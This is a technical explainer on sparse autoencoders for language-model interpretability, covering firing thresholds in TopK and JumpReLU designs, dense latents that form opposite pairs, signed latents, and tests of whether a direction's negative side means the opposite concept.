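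Two TopK latents i and j swap places in the ranking where eᵢ·x + bᵢ = eⱼ·x + bⱼ, a surface perpendicular to eᵢ − eⱼ rather than to eᵢ. Latent i can therefore switch off while its own pre-activation stays the same, because another latent's pre-activation has risen above it.

Bolik and colleagues give the example of a yellow shovel, which is still a shovel, so one might expect the latents for "shovel" to stay active when the latents for "yellow" join them. They can't all stay active if the number of active latents is fixed at k, because each newly active latent replaces another. Without a fixed k, wide enough autoencoders behaved as expected on artificial data. But when Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives in front of real nouns, latents that had been active on the noun alone still dropped out. Competition for a fixed number of places is therefore not the only reason that context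 changes which features count as present.

With BatchTopK, the same token could have different active latents in different batches. Bussmann and colleagues avoid this by switching to a single threshold for all latents after training. They set it by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. TopK autoencoders can also use a single threshold. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes released versions that store the average k-th largest pre-activation. Using that value as the threshold gives the same number of active latents on average.

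*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, which does not depend on the other latents in the example or batch. This holds once training has finished. During training, the other latents affect how much a latent can improve the reconstruction, and therefore the threshold it learns.

### Deriving the boundary from the cost of firing

A short calculation from *AbsTopK* shows where such boundaries come from. Suppose u is the value that would reconstruct the activation best if firing were free. The autoencoder may report any z from zero upwards, and it pays a fixed price λ whenever z is not zero. It then has to minimise

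½(z − u)² + λ·1[z ≠ 0]

where 1[z ≠ 0] is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. Staying silent costs u²/2. If the latent fires at all, its best value is u itself, which leaves no error and costs λ. Firing is cheaper when u²/2 > λ, or

u > √(2λ)

With λ = 0.5 the cutoff is 1. A value above it passes unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero, as in JumpReLU.

An L1 penalty is λz, so it grows with the reported value z. The best positive z is u − λ, provided that this is above zero. The cutoff falls to λ, and shrinkage occurs again because every value above the cutoff is reduced by λ.

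| Value of u | Fixed price, λ = 0.5 | L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

TopK caps the number of active latents at k instead of penalizing each one. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that this cap is equivalent to a separate penalty for each token, while BatchTopK has one common penalty for the whole batch. For token A above, TopK with k = 2 makes the same choice as a fixed penalty anywhere from 4.5 to 8, because the cutoff has to fall between 3 and 4. For token B, the equivalent penalty is between 0.02 and 0.32, so the penalty for firing is at least 14 times larger on token A. BatchTopK treats both tokens as if the penalty were between 0.32 and 0.5.

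In this calculation, the cutoff depends on the penalty for firing, not on the concept. A latent for dogs and a latent for French text both get a cutoff of 1, and quadrupling the penalty raises both to 2, although the language model and the text stay the same.

### Trained encoders with a threshold per latent

The derivation considers one latent at a time and assumes that its pre-activation is already the best value to output. Real encoders only approximate this. *AbsTopK* describes an autoencoder's encoder as one step of an iterative method, with learned weights to make up for the missing steps. The penalty in the firing rule can also differ from the one in the training loss.

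For JumpReLU, the condition that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived gives a better idea of what to expect. If the pre-activation is correct and the decoder direction has length 1, firing at the threshold reduces the squared error by θ². Setting this equal to λ gives θ = √λ. (The factor of 2 is missing because their loss does not halve the squared error.)

Now suppose that the pre-activation is sometimes wrong. Of the tokens at the threshold, a share q really contain the latent's direction to the extent indicated, and the rest contain none of it. Firing on a token of the second kind increases the error by θ², so the average gain is (2q − 1)θ², and the threshold satisfies

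θ = √(λ / (2q − 1))

With λ = 1, the threshold is 1 if q is 1, about 1.4 if q is 0.75 and about 2.2 if q is 0.6. A concept that the encoder detects cleanly can therefore have a lower threshold than one that it confuses with others. The share q usually increases with θ, so the threshold is the value of θ at which the two together satisfy the equation. As λ approaches zero, the threshold approaches the point where half of the tokens at the boundary have the feature.

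The conclusion that the penalty λ alone sets the boundary only partly applies to learned thresholds, which also depend on how reliable the evidence for each concept is. But in this example no threshold can fall below √λ, even if the evidence is perfect, and the researcher still chooses λ.

Many researchers now choose the price indirectly, by setting a target for the average number of active latents, known as L0. One such penalty from Rajamanoharan and colleagues is

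λ(L0/target − 1)²

Below the target, this penalty decreases as more latents fire. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-1.7B with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. On average across layers, the choice of target had a limited effect on how much of the variance in the activations the autoencoders explained, although the higher target generally preserved the model's predictions better. Doubling the target therefore makes about twice as many features count as present in the same model. The two sets of autoencoders also learned different directions, so the additional features are not simply those that had just missed a higher threshold.

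Yin and colleagues point out that a latent's threshold can be absorbed into its weights. Dividing the latent's encoder weights and bias by its threshold, and multiplying its decoder direction by the same number, changes the threshold to 1 without changing the output. A threshold of 3 is therefore not necessarily stricter than one of 0.5, and thresholds can be compared between latents only if their decoder directions have a standard length. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed that length at 1 in their JumpReLU autoencoders, so their thresholds measure the smallest contribution an active latent can make to the reconstruction.

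A fixed penalty each time a latent fires also affects which latents training produces. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones did, and these frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret. A plausible reason is that an L1 penalty grows with a latent's value, so it discourages large values on many tokens, while a fixed penalty is the same for large and small values. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, and human raters found randomly chosen latents about equally interpretable for all three types of autoencoder.

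### Instability and noise

Learned thresholds can destabilise training. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, training broke down at one location in the language model SmolLM3-3B, where activations had the widest range of sizes. The thresholds were frozen at first, and in the main run the problem began a median of eight steps after they were unfrozen. It spread through latents that had stopped firing. Resetting the thresholds of those latents whenever the latents were reinitialised prevented the breakdown in every run where it was used. The problem was specific to this location, but it shows that a final threshold may depend on the training procedure as well as on the balance between gain and penalty.

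A latent's value may not need to jump at the threshold. Yin and colleagues replaced the firing rules of trained autoencoders with a ratio of two polynomials, cut off at zero and shared by all latents. This function rises steeply from zero but has no jump. Before further training of the weights, the modified autoencoders came within 1–3% of the reconstruction error of the JumpReLU and TopK originals. After fine-tuning, they reconstructed activations better than the originals with the same average number of active latents. Each latent still has a boundary between inactive and active, but its value can rise from zero there.

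Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how consistently the rules separate active latents from inactive ones. They trained autoencoders with random noise added to the pre-activations before the firing rule, then ran the same token twice with different noise. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active both times divided by the number active at least once. Two random selections of 256 latents would have an overlap of 0.07.

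| Starting noise level | TopK overlap | JumpReLU overlap | JumpReLU latents active (target 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 270 |
| 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 331 |
| 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 203 |
| 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 122 |

TopK was fragile because the pre-activations on either side of its cutoff were almost equal. In an autoencoder trained without noise, the median gap between the k-th largest and the next was 0.0001. Even the lowest noise level was hundreds of times larger than that, which is enough to reorder them. A JumpReLU latent changes state only if the noise carries it across its own threshold, which happens less often.

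JumpReLU had a different weakness. At the two highest noise levels, training failed to control how many latents fired, because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. A more stable selection didn't guarantee a better reconstruction. At noise levels where the number of active latents stayed between 240 and 320, the overlap hardly changed for JumpReLU, while the share of variance explained varied from 0.68 to 0.79.

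Baker and Li used a single one-layer model, and their autoencoders kept 256 of 2,048 latents. Keeping so many probably crowds the ranking around the cutoff, so the gaps could be wider in the much sparser autoencoders that researchers usually train. The noise was also artificial, since an ordinary autoencoder always produces the same output for the same activation vector. But two slightly different activation vectors can still put the same latent on opposite sides of the cutoff, and with gaps this small, the weakest latents that TopK keeps are nearly interchangeable with those ranked just below the cutoff.

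## Why trained sparse autoencoders contain pairs of opposite latents

A threshold suits a feature that is absent from most tokens, but some quantities are always present. Every token has a position in its sentence, and a language model has some degree of confidence about every next word. If a model stores such a quantity as one number along a direction, a sparse autoencoder whose latents can't be negative may have to split it between two opposite latents. Trained autoencoders contain many opposite pairs. These pairs could come from two-sided variables in the language model, or from the way autoencoders handle any quantity that varies across all tokens.

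### Dense latents and the antipodality score

A *dense* latent is active on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%. Many researchers have treated dense latents as a defect because they tend to be hard to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that averaging interpretability over randomly chosen latents can be misleading, because a few latents that fire very often but make little sense barely lower the average. They explored weighting each latent by how often it fires.

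Sun and colleagues argued in June 2025 that dense latents mostly reflect the language model. They studied Gemma Scope, a published collection of JumpReLU autoencoders trained on the layers of Gemma 2 2B, and noticed that many dense latents had a partner pointing almost exactly the other way. To measure this, they gave each latent i an *antipodality score*:

sᵢ = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

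Here e and d are the encoder and decoder directions, and cos is cosine similarity. The score is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1. For example, an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.96 give a score of 0.91. If the decoders are opposite but the encoders are at right angles, the score is zero. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked for these and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were near −1.

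The score rose strongly with density, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in TopK autoencoders that Sun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, so it isn't limited to JumpReLU.

A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, adds that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This is expected if they split a single quantity, but their opposite directions nearly guarantee it anyway. When one latent's projection rises, its partner's falls by the same amount, so both can fire together only if the sum of their encoder biases exceeds the sum of their thresholds.

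### Retraining without the dense directions

If dense latents were a by-product of training, they should come back whichever directions the activations contained. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder and find the subspace that its dense latents span.
2. Remove that subspace from the activations by setting the components within it to zero.
3. Train a new autoencoder on what is left.
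4. As a control, repeat the removal and retraining with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The autoencoder trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. This held with both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps and did not fall with longer training.

Two opposite latents lie on the same line, so removing paired latents deletes only about half as many dimensions as removing an equal number of unpaired ones. Removing the dense latents still had the larger effect. But they probably also account for much more of the variation in the activations, and a stricter control would have removed directions with as much variance.

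The experiment is good evidence that dense latents come from particular directions in the residual stream, but it provides little evidence about sign. This is because any quantity that varies on most tokens would produce dense latents, and removing its direction would remove those latents, whether or not the model uses a zero somewhere in the middle of its range.

It also doesn't show that each pair corresponds to a separate variable. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points found the same dense subspace but different latents within it. If a model stored position and confidence along two perpendicular directions, and tokens formed a round cloud in the plane they span, two pairs of latents along any other perpendicular axes in that plane would reconstruct the cloud just as well and with the same sparsity. Sun and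 colleagues suspect that this happens because dense latents are active together so often that training only weakly favors one set of axes over another.

### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six kinds with automated tests:

| Kind | What identifies it |
|---|---|
| Position | Its projection rises or falls with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
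| Context-binding | Steering along it moves the model's text towards one of the topics of the current passage |
| Nullspace | Much of its encoder direction lies in dimensions that hardly affect next-token scores directly |
| Alphabet | It raises or lowers the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter |
| Meaningful-word | It fires according to whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
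| Principal component | It lies close to the direction along which activations vary most |

Position is the clearest example. Sun and colleagues computed the rank correlation, over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, between each latent's projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. They counted a latent as tracking position if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents for position in the sentence and paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraphs. A model always needs information about position, for instance to predict when a sentence will end. That would explain why the information is present on every token.

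Distance from the start of a sentence is never negative. Two opposite latents along a direction that represents this distance would divide sentences into an earlier and a later part, but the idea of position does not determine where the division should fall.

One pair of nullspace latents is better evidence for a single variable with two useful sides. Their combined activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. To test for a causal effect, Sun and colleagues fixed the component of the activations along one latent's decoder direction at the value given by the decoder bias. This changed the entropy much more than doing the same for randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank when they held constant the factor by which the model rescales activations before predicting a token. The model therefore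 seems to use this direction to regulate the confidence of its predictions, partly by changing the length of the activation vector.

Context-binding pairs are stranger, because the subjects they separate change from text to text. In one passage, a latent at layer 12 was active on facts about a casino and its partner on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. To find out whether the model uses these directions, Sun and colleagues ran the following experiment:

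1. Give Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collect the phrases on which each latent of the pair was active for at least five tokens in a row.
2. Let the model continue the passage without steering.
3. Remove the components of the activations along the pair, add one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that passage, and let the model continue again. Do the same for the other latent.
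4. Ask another language model whether each continuation is closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

When steering changed the judgement, the change was often in the intended direction (81.5% of the time for one pair at layer 13). For the eleven best pairs, 2–5% of cases were unclear when the judge compared the continuation with phrases from the same passage, and 53–80% were unclear when the phrases came from other passages. These pairs may act as registers that mark which of the current topics is active. But the evidence comes from pairs chosen for their high scores, and Sun and colleagues can't rule out an unidentified abstract property with a fixed meaning. Whether the two latents of a pair mean opposite things is a separate question.

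Not every dense latent has an opposite. Alphabet latents, which made up a fifth of all dense latents at layer 25 (21 latents), had a wide range of antipodality scores. The latent for the letter R was active on 16% of tokens. The six kinds together covered fewer than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Signed latents remove the pairs

The pairs disappear when latents can be negative. Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* cites this result from Sun and colleagues, who used an AbsTopK firing rule.

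The pairs disappear when latents can take negative values. This shows that the autoencoder uses two latents for one line because its latents can't be negative, as *AbsTopK* predicts for a two-sided concept. But a signed latent would also replace a pair that had split sentence position at an arbitrary point, or a pair of unrelated features, so the disappearance of a pair doesn't show that it represented a two-sided concept.

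Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, suppose that activations contain a dense, low-dimensional part that the model needs but that doesn't suit sparse latents. They add a small linear bottleneck alongside the autoencoder to absorb it. Each coordinate in the bottleneck can be positive or negative and has no activation threshold, so it can represent two opposite directions without a pair of latents.

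### Opposite latents for one-dimensional data

Dorrell's theory explains why splitting a dense quantity in two is the best solution for an autoencoder with non-negative latents. The data is as simple as possible, a single number x for each token, so there are only two decoder directions, up and down. The autoencoder reconstructs x as a bias b plus the values of the latents that point up, minus the values of those that point down. Its loss includes an L1 penalty on the average of those values.

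Start with a penalty so small that the autoencoder reconstructs every number exactly. A token at x then needs a total latent value of |x − b|, its distance from the bias. With a latent available in each direction, the average cost is

average of |x − b|

which is lowest when b is the median. No more than half of the numbers can lie above the median and no more than half below it, so neither latent fires on more than half of the tokens.

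For tokens with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a pair of opposite latents with the bias at the median, 0, has an average activation of 6/5 = 1.2. A single latent can reconstruct the same values if the bias moves to the lowest one, but its activations are then 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.0. The pair has the lower average because no token is more than 2 away from the bias.

The median of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 is 0, which is also the lowest number. One latent pointing up is therefore enough, with an average penalty of 0.4, and a latent pointing down would never fire. In general, one latent is enough if at least half of the tokens share the lowest value (or the highest, in which case the latent points down).

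Dorrell also found that adding a third latent for a group of unusually high values wouldn't help, because two latents that point the same way incur the same total penalty as a single latent that replaces both. In a simulation with ten latents and a single input, only two latents were in use after gradient descent, and their values matched the theory.

### The exact solution with a penalty

With a larger penalty, exact reconstruction is no longer the best choice. Dorrell's loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the latents' values, averaged over tokens, with decoder directions of length 1. The best contributions from the two latents are

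- up: x − b − λ, or 0 if that is negative
- down: b − x − λ, or 0 if that is negative

so both are silent within a distance λ of the bias, and the usual L1 shrinkage reduces every contribution outside that band by λ.

The bias b settles where the pulls from the tokens on its two sides balance. A token further than λ from b pulls with strength λ, and a closer token pulls in proportion to its distance. As λ approaches zero, every token that isn't at b pulls equally hard, so the balance point is the median, with equal numbers of tokens on each side (apart from tokens at b itself).

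Dorrell also derives a test for whether one latent is enough: adding another lowers the loss if some token's reconstruction error exceeds λ. Let q be the share of tokens at the lowest value. For a small penalty, the best solution with one upward latent leaves an error of

λ(1 − q)/q

on those tokens. For −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, the share q is 1/5 and the error is 4λ, so a second latent helps. With λ = 0.1, the lowest possible loss is 0.36 with one latent and 0.232 with two. For 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, q is 4/5 and the error is λ/4, so one latent is enough. The error equals λ when q is one half, which agrees with the argument from the median.

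In the exact solution, the bias also moves as the penalty λ grows. For the values 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, the bias is λ/4, so it rises from the median, 0, to the mean, 0.4, as λ increases from 0 to 1.6. The latent stops firing when λ reaches 1.6.

### Other firing rules

This derivation doesn't quite fit the autoencoders in which Sun and colleagues found the pairs, because those used JumpReLU and TopK, which don't penalise large values. Dorrell treats the L1 problem as a simplified model for all of these designs and lists the differences between it and particular encoders among the theory's limits.

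The difference matters even for five numbers. The table compares a pair starting at the median with one latent starting at the lowest number, assuming exact reconstruction. An L1 penalty depends on the average value, and a fixed penalty for firing depends on the share of tokens on which a latent fires.

| Numbers | Average value: pair | Average value: one latent | Share firing: pair | Share firing: one latent |
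|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 80% | 80% |
| −2, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% | 20% |

An L1 penalty favours the pair in the first three rows, while a fixed penalty for each active latent favours it only in the second. The fixed penalty favours neither arrangement in the first row and a single latent in the third. It makes the most common value the best starting point, because tokens at that value incur no penalty.

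Real activations rarely repeat a value exactly, but a JumpReLU latent is also inactive on tokens close to its starting point, so it avoids the most penalty by starting where tokens are most concentrated. A bell-shaped distribution peaks near its median, so both penalties favour a pair that starts in the middle. The theory therefore probably explains most dense pairs correctly, but a skewed distribution could be an exception.

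The fixed penalty also removes the limit of one half on the share of tokens that activate a latent, as the third row shows. Dorrell cites the observation that dense latents fire on at most 50% of tokens as support for the theory. Sun and colleagues describe dense latents as active on 10–50% of tokens, but they also mention earlier reports of latents active on more than half.

### How the data and the penalty set zero, sign and number

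In this account, a quantity has no fixed zero point before training. Training places the bias where it makes the sparsity penalty on the code lowest, and the bias's position determines how many latents the quantity needs and which way they point.

Suppose a property is either absent, with the value 0, or present, with the value 1. If it is present on 40% of tokens, the median is 0, and the solution with the lowest sparsity penalty is a latent that fires when the property is present. If it is present on 60%, the median is 1, and the best solution is a latent that points from 1 toward 0 and fires when the property is absent. A fixed penalty for each firing gives the same result. Even if the language model stored the property in the same way in both cases, a change in the mixture of training texts would be enough to turn a latent for the property into a latent for its absence.

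A property with only two values never needs a pair of opposite latents, because the bias can represent the more common value and a single latent can represent the other. A pair therefore indicates that activations spread out on both sides of a middle value. Sentence position or a contrast between real opposites would produce such a pair.

Changing the penalty λ alone can change how many latents represent a quantity. For the numbers 0, 0, 1, 6, 6 and λ = 0.5, the bias is 1. The upward latent contributes 4.5 to each 6, and the downward latent contributes 0.5 to each 0. If λ rises to 2.5, the bias moves to 2 and the zeros fall inside the silent band, so only the upward latent still fires.

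In more than one dimension, the bias under a small penalty is the geometric median of the data. The autoencoder then needs one latent for each ray from the bias that passes through at least one data point more than λ from the bias. Dorrell trained 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross. The bias settled at the centre, and only four latents were active, one for each arm.

An autoencoder applied to activations with a different distribution keeps its old biases, so its latents can fire at very different rates. Dorrell ran an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unchanged, on activations from other layers for the same text. In the first 40 positions of each passage, one latent fired on 6–38% of tokens at layer 8, depending on position, and on all tokens at layer 6. The tokens were ordinary ones such as "the" and commas, so the latent had stopped distinguishing some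 early tokens from others.

Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents in trained autoencoders that point in nearly the same direction as the decoder bias or nearly the opposite direction. This may be because tokens differ in how much of the activations' common component they contain, and these latents adjust the fixed amount that the bias supplies.

### Why sparse latents seldom form pairs

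Because the antipodality score rises with density, opposite partners are much less common among sparse latents. This counts against the idea that language models store rare contrasts as simple axes, because sparse autoencoders should learn pairs for those axes too. Suppose that among 100 tokens, one has the value −1, one has the value 1, and the other 98 are at 0. If the penalty equals the activation, a pair of latents starting at 0 has an average penalty of 0.02 per token. A single latent starting at −1 would need an activation of 1 on each of the 98 neutral tokens and 2 on the highest one, for an average penalty of 1.00. A fixed penalty for firing also favours the pair, which fires on 2% of tokens, while the single latent fires on 99%.

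Unrelated features that share a line, as in the toy model of superposition, should also produce sparse opposite pairs. The low scores suggest that unrelated features rarely share a line exactly in the layers of Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 that Sun and colleagues examined.

A model could still have sparse axes that an autoencoder fails to represent as pairs of opposite latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tested an easy version of the problem, using artificial data made entirely of opposite features that never occurred together. Even on this data, a signed autoencoder recovered the axes less well as more of them were active in the same example.

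A second possibility follows from Dorrell's analysis of large dictionaries. Suppose "queen" is represented by 1 unit of a royalty direction plus 0.5 units of a perpendicular sex direction, and "king" by 1 unit of royalty minus 0.5 units of sex. Separate latents for royalty and femaleness would need a total value of 1.5 to reconstruct "queen", while a single latent pointing in the direction of "queen" would need only about 1.12, the length of the vector. If the autoencoder has enough latents, training will therefore favor one for "queen" and another for "king". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they don't count as opposites, even though female and male are exact opposites along the sex direction in this example.

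This may also explain why dense quantities still have pairs of opposite latents. Sentence position occurs together with almost every other feature, and no dictionary is large enough to hold a latent for each combination. For sparse contrasts, comparing differences between latents would help. If "queen" minus "king" were parallel to "actress" minus "actor", the activations would share a direction for sex even though no single latent represented it.

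## Whether the negative side of a direction means the opposite

In that example, "king" and "queen" are opposites by construction. With a trained network, researchers usually find a direction first and then have to work out what its negative side means.

### Four meanings of a negative value

Negative values can represent the opposite concept. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* describes a latent in the language model Pythia-1B that has one sign on concrete, countable nouns and the other sign on abstract plurals.

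The negative side of a direction can also mean that a concept is absent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed directions by taking the mean activation under instructions to show a persona trait, such as "evil", and subtracting the mean activation under neutral instructions. The negative side of such a direction leads back to ordinary answers, and nothing in the method makes it lead to saintly ones.

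The negative side may represent a different concept. Another Pythia-1B latent is positive in sentences about education-reform groups and negative in text about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch, two subjects that are not opposites.

Finally, the model may not use negative values. Suppose only one neuron reads a direction r, and it computes ReLU(r·x − 3). Projections of −1 and −4 both give an output of 0, so the difference between them has no effect on the rest of the computation.

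| Negative values mean | Texts with strongly negative values | Effect of pushing further that way |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite | Share a property that contrasts with the positive one | The output moves towards the opposite |
| Absence | Share only the lack of the positive property | The output loses the concept and gains nothing in its place |
| An unrelated concept | Share some other property | The output moves towards that property |
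| Nothing the model uses | Need have nothing in common | None |

Telling these apart takes both reading texts and pushing activations, because reading texts doesn't show whether the model uses the negative side, and pushing activations may not show whether the two sides are opposites. The sign of a single projection is even weaker evidence. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that in the most common type of steering failure it examined, the activation had a negative projection onto the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, but a negative projection could also mean that the model encodes the opposite, or that zero is in the wrong place.

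### A latent with a two-sided dead zone

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues built an autoencoder whose latents can take either sign, and then tested what the two signs meant. Each latent works as follows:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from the activation vector and take the dot product with the latent's decoder direction. Call the result t.
2. Compute a gate score, αt + β, with a learned scale α and bias β.
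3. If the score is above a threshold δ⁺, the latent is positive. If it is below −δ⁻, the latent is negative. Anywhere between the two, in the *dead zone*, its value is zero.
4. Outside the dead zone, compute the latent's value from t with a separate learned scale and offset.

If both scales are 1, the bias and offset are 0, and both thresholds are 2, then inputs of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give values of −3, 0, 0 and 3. The thresholds determine whether the latent fires, but they aren't subtracted from its value, so they don't shrink it the way an L1 penalty does.

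Two separate thresholds add no real flexibility. For example, thresholds of 3 above and 1 below with β = 0 make the same decisions as thresholds of 2 on both sides with β = −1. Unequal thresholds only shift the middle of the dead zone, so they are not evidence that a concept is harder to detect on one side. In the trained autoencoders, the median dead zone was 6.7 to 11.7 standard deviations of the gate score wide, depending on where in the model the activations came from, so a latent is inactive on nearly every token and activates only at extreme scores.

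Wieciech and colleagues compared this design with one-sided Gated autoencoders at three places in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B: the output of an attention layer, the output of an MLP (the block of neurons that follows attention) and the residual stream. The 16,384 signed latents reconstructed activations about as well as 32,768 one-sided ones. To see how much of this is due to the signs, they also trained one-sided autoencoders with 16,384 latents. The table gives the signed autoencoder's R² minus that of each one-sided autoencoder, with an average of 64 active latents. The last column is the share of signed latents that fired often enough on both sides to calibrate each side separately.

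| Activations | Against 32,768 one-sided latents | Against 16,384 one-sided latents | Latents used on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.016 | +0.017 | 28% |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 | 14% |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | 48% |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.022 | +0.013 | 77% |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.007 | −0.006 | 32% |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 | 8% |

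The two columns of differences are nearly the same, so doubling the number of latents barely helped the one-sided autoencoders. It is therefore less impressive that signed autoencoders matched them with half as many latents. Allowing signed activations did help on MLP outputs, however.

On artificial data made of 128 signed axes, doubling the width from 128 to 256 latents reduced the one-sided error from 0.0130 to 0.0100. With 128 signed latents, the error was also 0.0100. If real activations consisted mostly of such axes, doubling should help on them too, unless training failed to use the additional latents.

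Packing two unrelated features into one signed latent saves space but can cost accuracy. Suppose two features never occur together and their directions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, which is zero or negative. If one signed latent represents both, the smallest share of their squared length that it can lose is

(1 + c)/2

This is zero for exactly opposite directions, a quarter for c = −0.5 and a half for perpendicular directions. Training therefore favours pairs of features that point in nearly opposite directions and rarely occur together. The formula doesn't depend on what the features mean.

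### The blinded audit

Wieciech and colleagues tested whether the two sides of a latent were opposites. They sampled 25 latents that fired on both sides from each of the six autoencoders, 150 in total. For each side they collected 12 passages, eight from its strongest activations and four from random ones, and highlighted the token on which the latent fired. They removed all labels and activation values. Two advanced language models then acted as judges. Each described the two sides and then classified them as coherent opposites, different things from the same domain, unrelated, or unclear.

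The judges found coherent opposition in 2 of the 135 items on which they reached a consensus, or 1.5%. Both judges independently described the contrast between concrete and abstract nouns. They called the two sides unrelated in 64% of the signed latents and in 65% of the controls, which combined sides from two random latents. Other methods did no better, with 59% for AbsTopK latents and 63% for pairs of one-sided latents with opposing directions. *AbsTopK*'s latent for "man" and "woman" may be a real axis, but it was chosen as an illustration, and such examples appear to be rare.

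The audit also tested the judges. Their level of agreement was halfway between chance and perfect (κ = 0.50). Both recognised all four clear opposites among the test items. When the passages shown as two sides all came from the same side of one latent, the judges called them related only 75% of the time. They therefore missed some relationships, so the true share of unrelated pairs may be below 64%. These misses are unlikely to explain why the signed latents looked so much like random pairings.

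A larger limitation is that many of the latents were hard to interpret. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of them, or about 54 latents. Two oppositions among those would still be less than 4%, so the rate is low even where the judges had a fair chance of spotting one. The sample covers two models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, at one level of sparsity. Larger models could have more nameable axes.

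### Pushing a latent in both directions

The same signed latents looked much more like axes when Wieciech and colleagues changed their values. In 12 passages per latent, they replaced the latent's contribution with one of seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and left the rest of the activation vector unchanged. They recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. A latent's score is the negative of the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the changes at the two extremes.

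Suppose a signed latent represents legal terms on its positive side and beetles on its negative side. The last column shows a direction for which positive and negative pushes merely disrupt the model in the same way.

| Next word | Strong positive push | Strong negative push | Negative push that only disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| court | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| judge | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| wing | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
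| beetle | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score | | 1 | −1 |

The signed latents scored 0.83 on average. Averages for individual locations ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 in Pythia-1B and from 0.52 to 0.80 in SmolLM3-3B. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Pushes of the same size along random directions scored between −0.49 and −0.35, so pushing either way along a random direction tended to raise the same words and lower the same words.

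A positive score is not surprising by itself. If a push is small enough, any smooth function responds almost linearly, and reversing the push reverses the response. With larger pushes there is also a curved part of the response that is the same in both directions. Let A be the variance, across the vocabulary, of the part that reverses and B the variance of the part that doesn't. If the two parts are uncorrelated and the pushes are equally large, the score is

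(A − B)/(A + B)

A score of 0.83 means that A is about 11 times B, and a score of −0.4 means that A is less than half of B. The high scores therefore show that the response of later layers depends on sign much more for these directions than for random ones, so the negative side probably affects the model's computation.

Wieciech and colleagues also drove pairs of one-sided latents in opposition and got scores between −0.38 and −0.71. These pairs may not be comparable to the dense pairs that Sun and colleagues found, whose cosines were close to −1, so the apparent conflict between the two results may not be real. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calls its pairs "near-antipodal" and matched them by cosine, but doesn't report the cosines. Matching finds the most nearly opposite partners available, which among sparse latents may not be close to opposite. If two decoder directions were exactly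 opposite, raising one latent would be the same edit as lowering the other, and the pair should behave much like one signed latent. The negative scores suggest that these pairs were well short of exactly opposite, so they provide little evidence about dense pairs.

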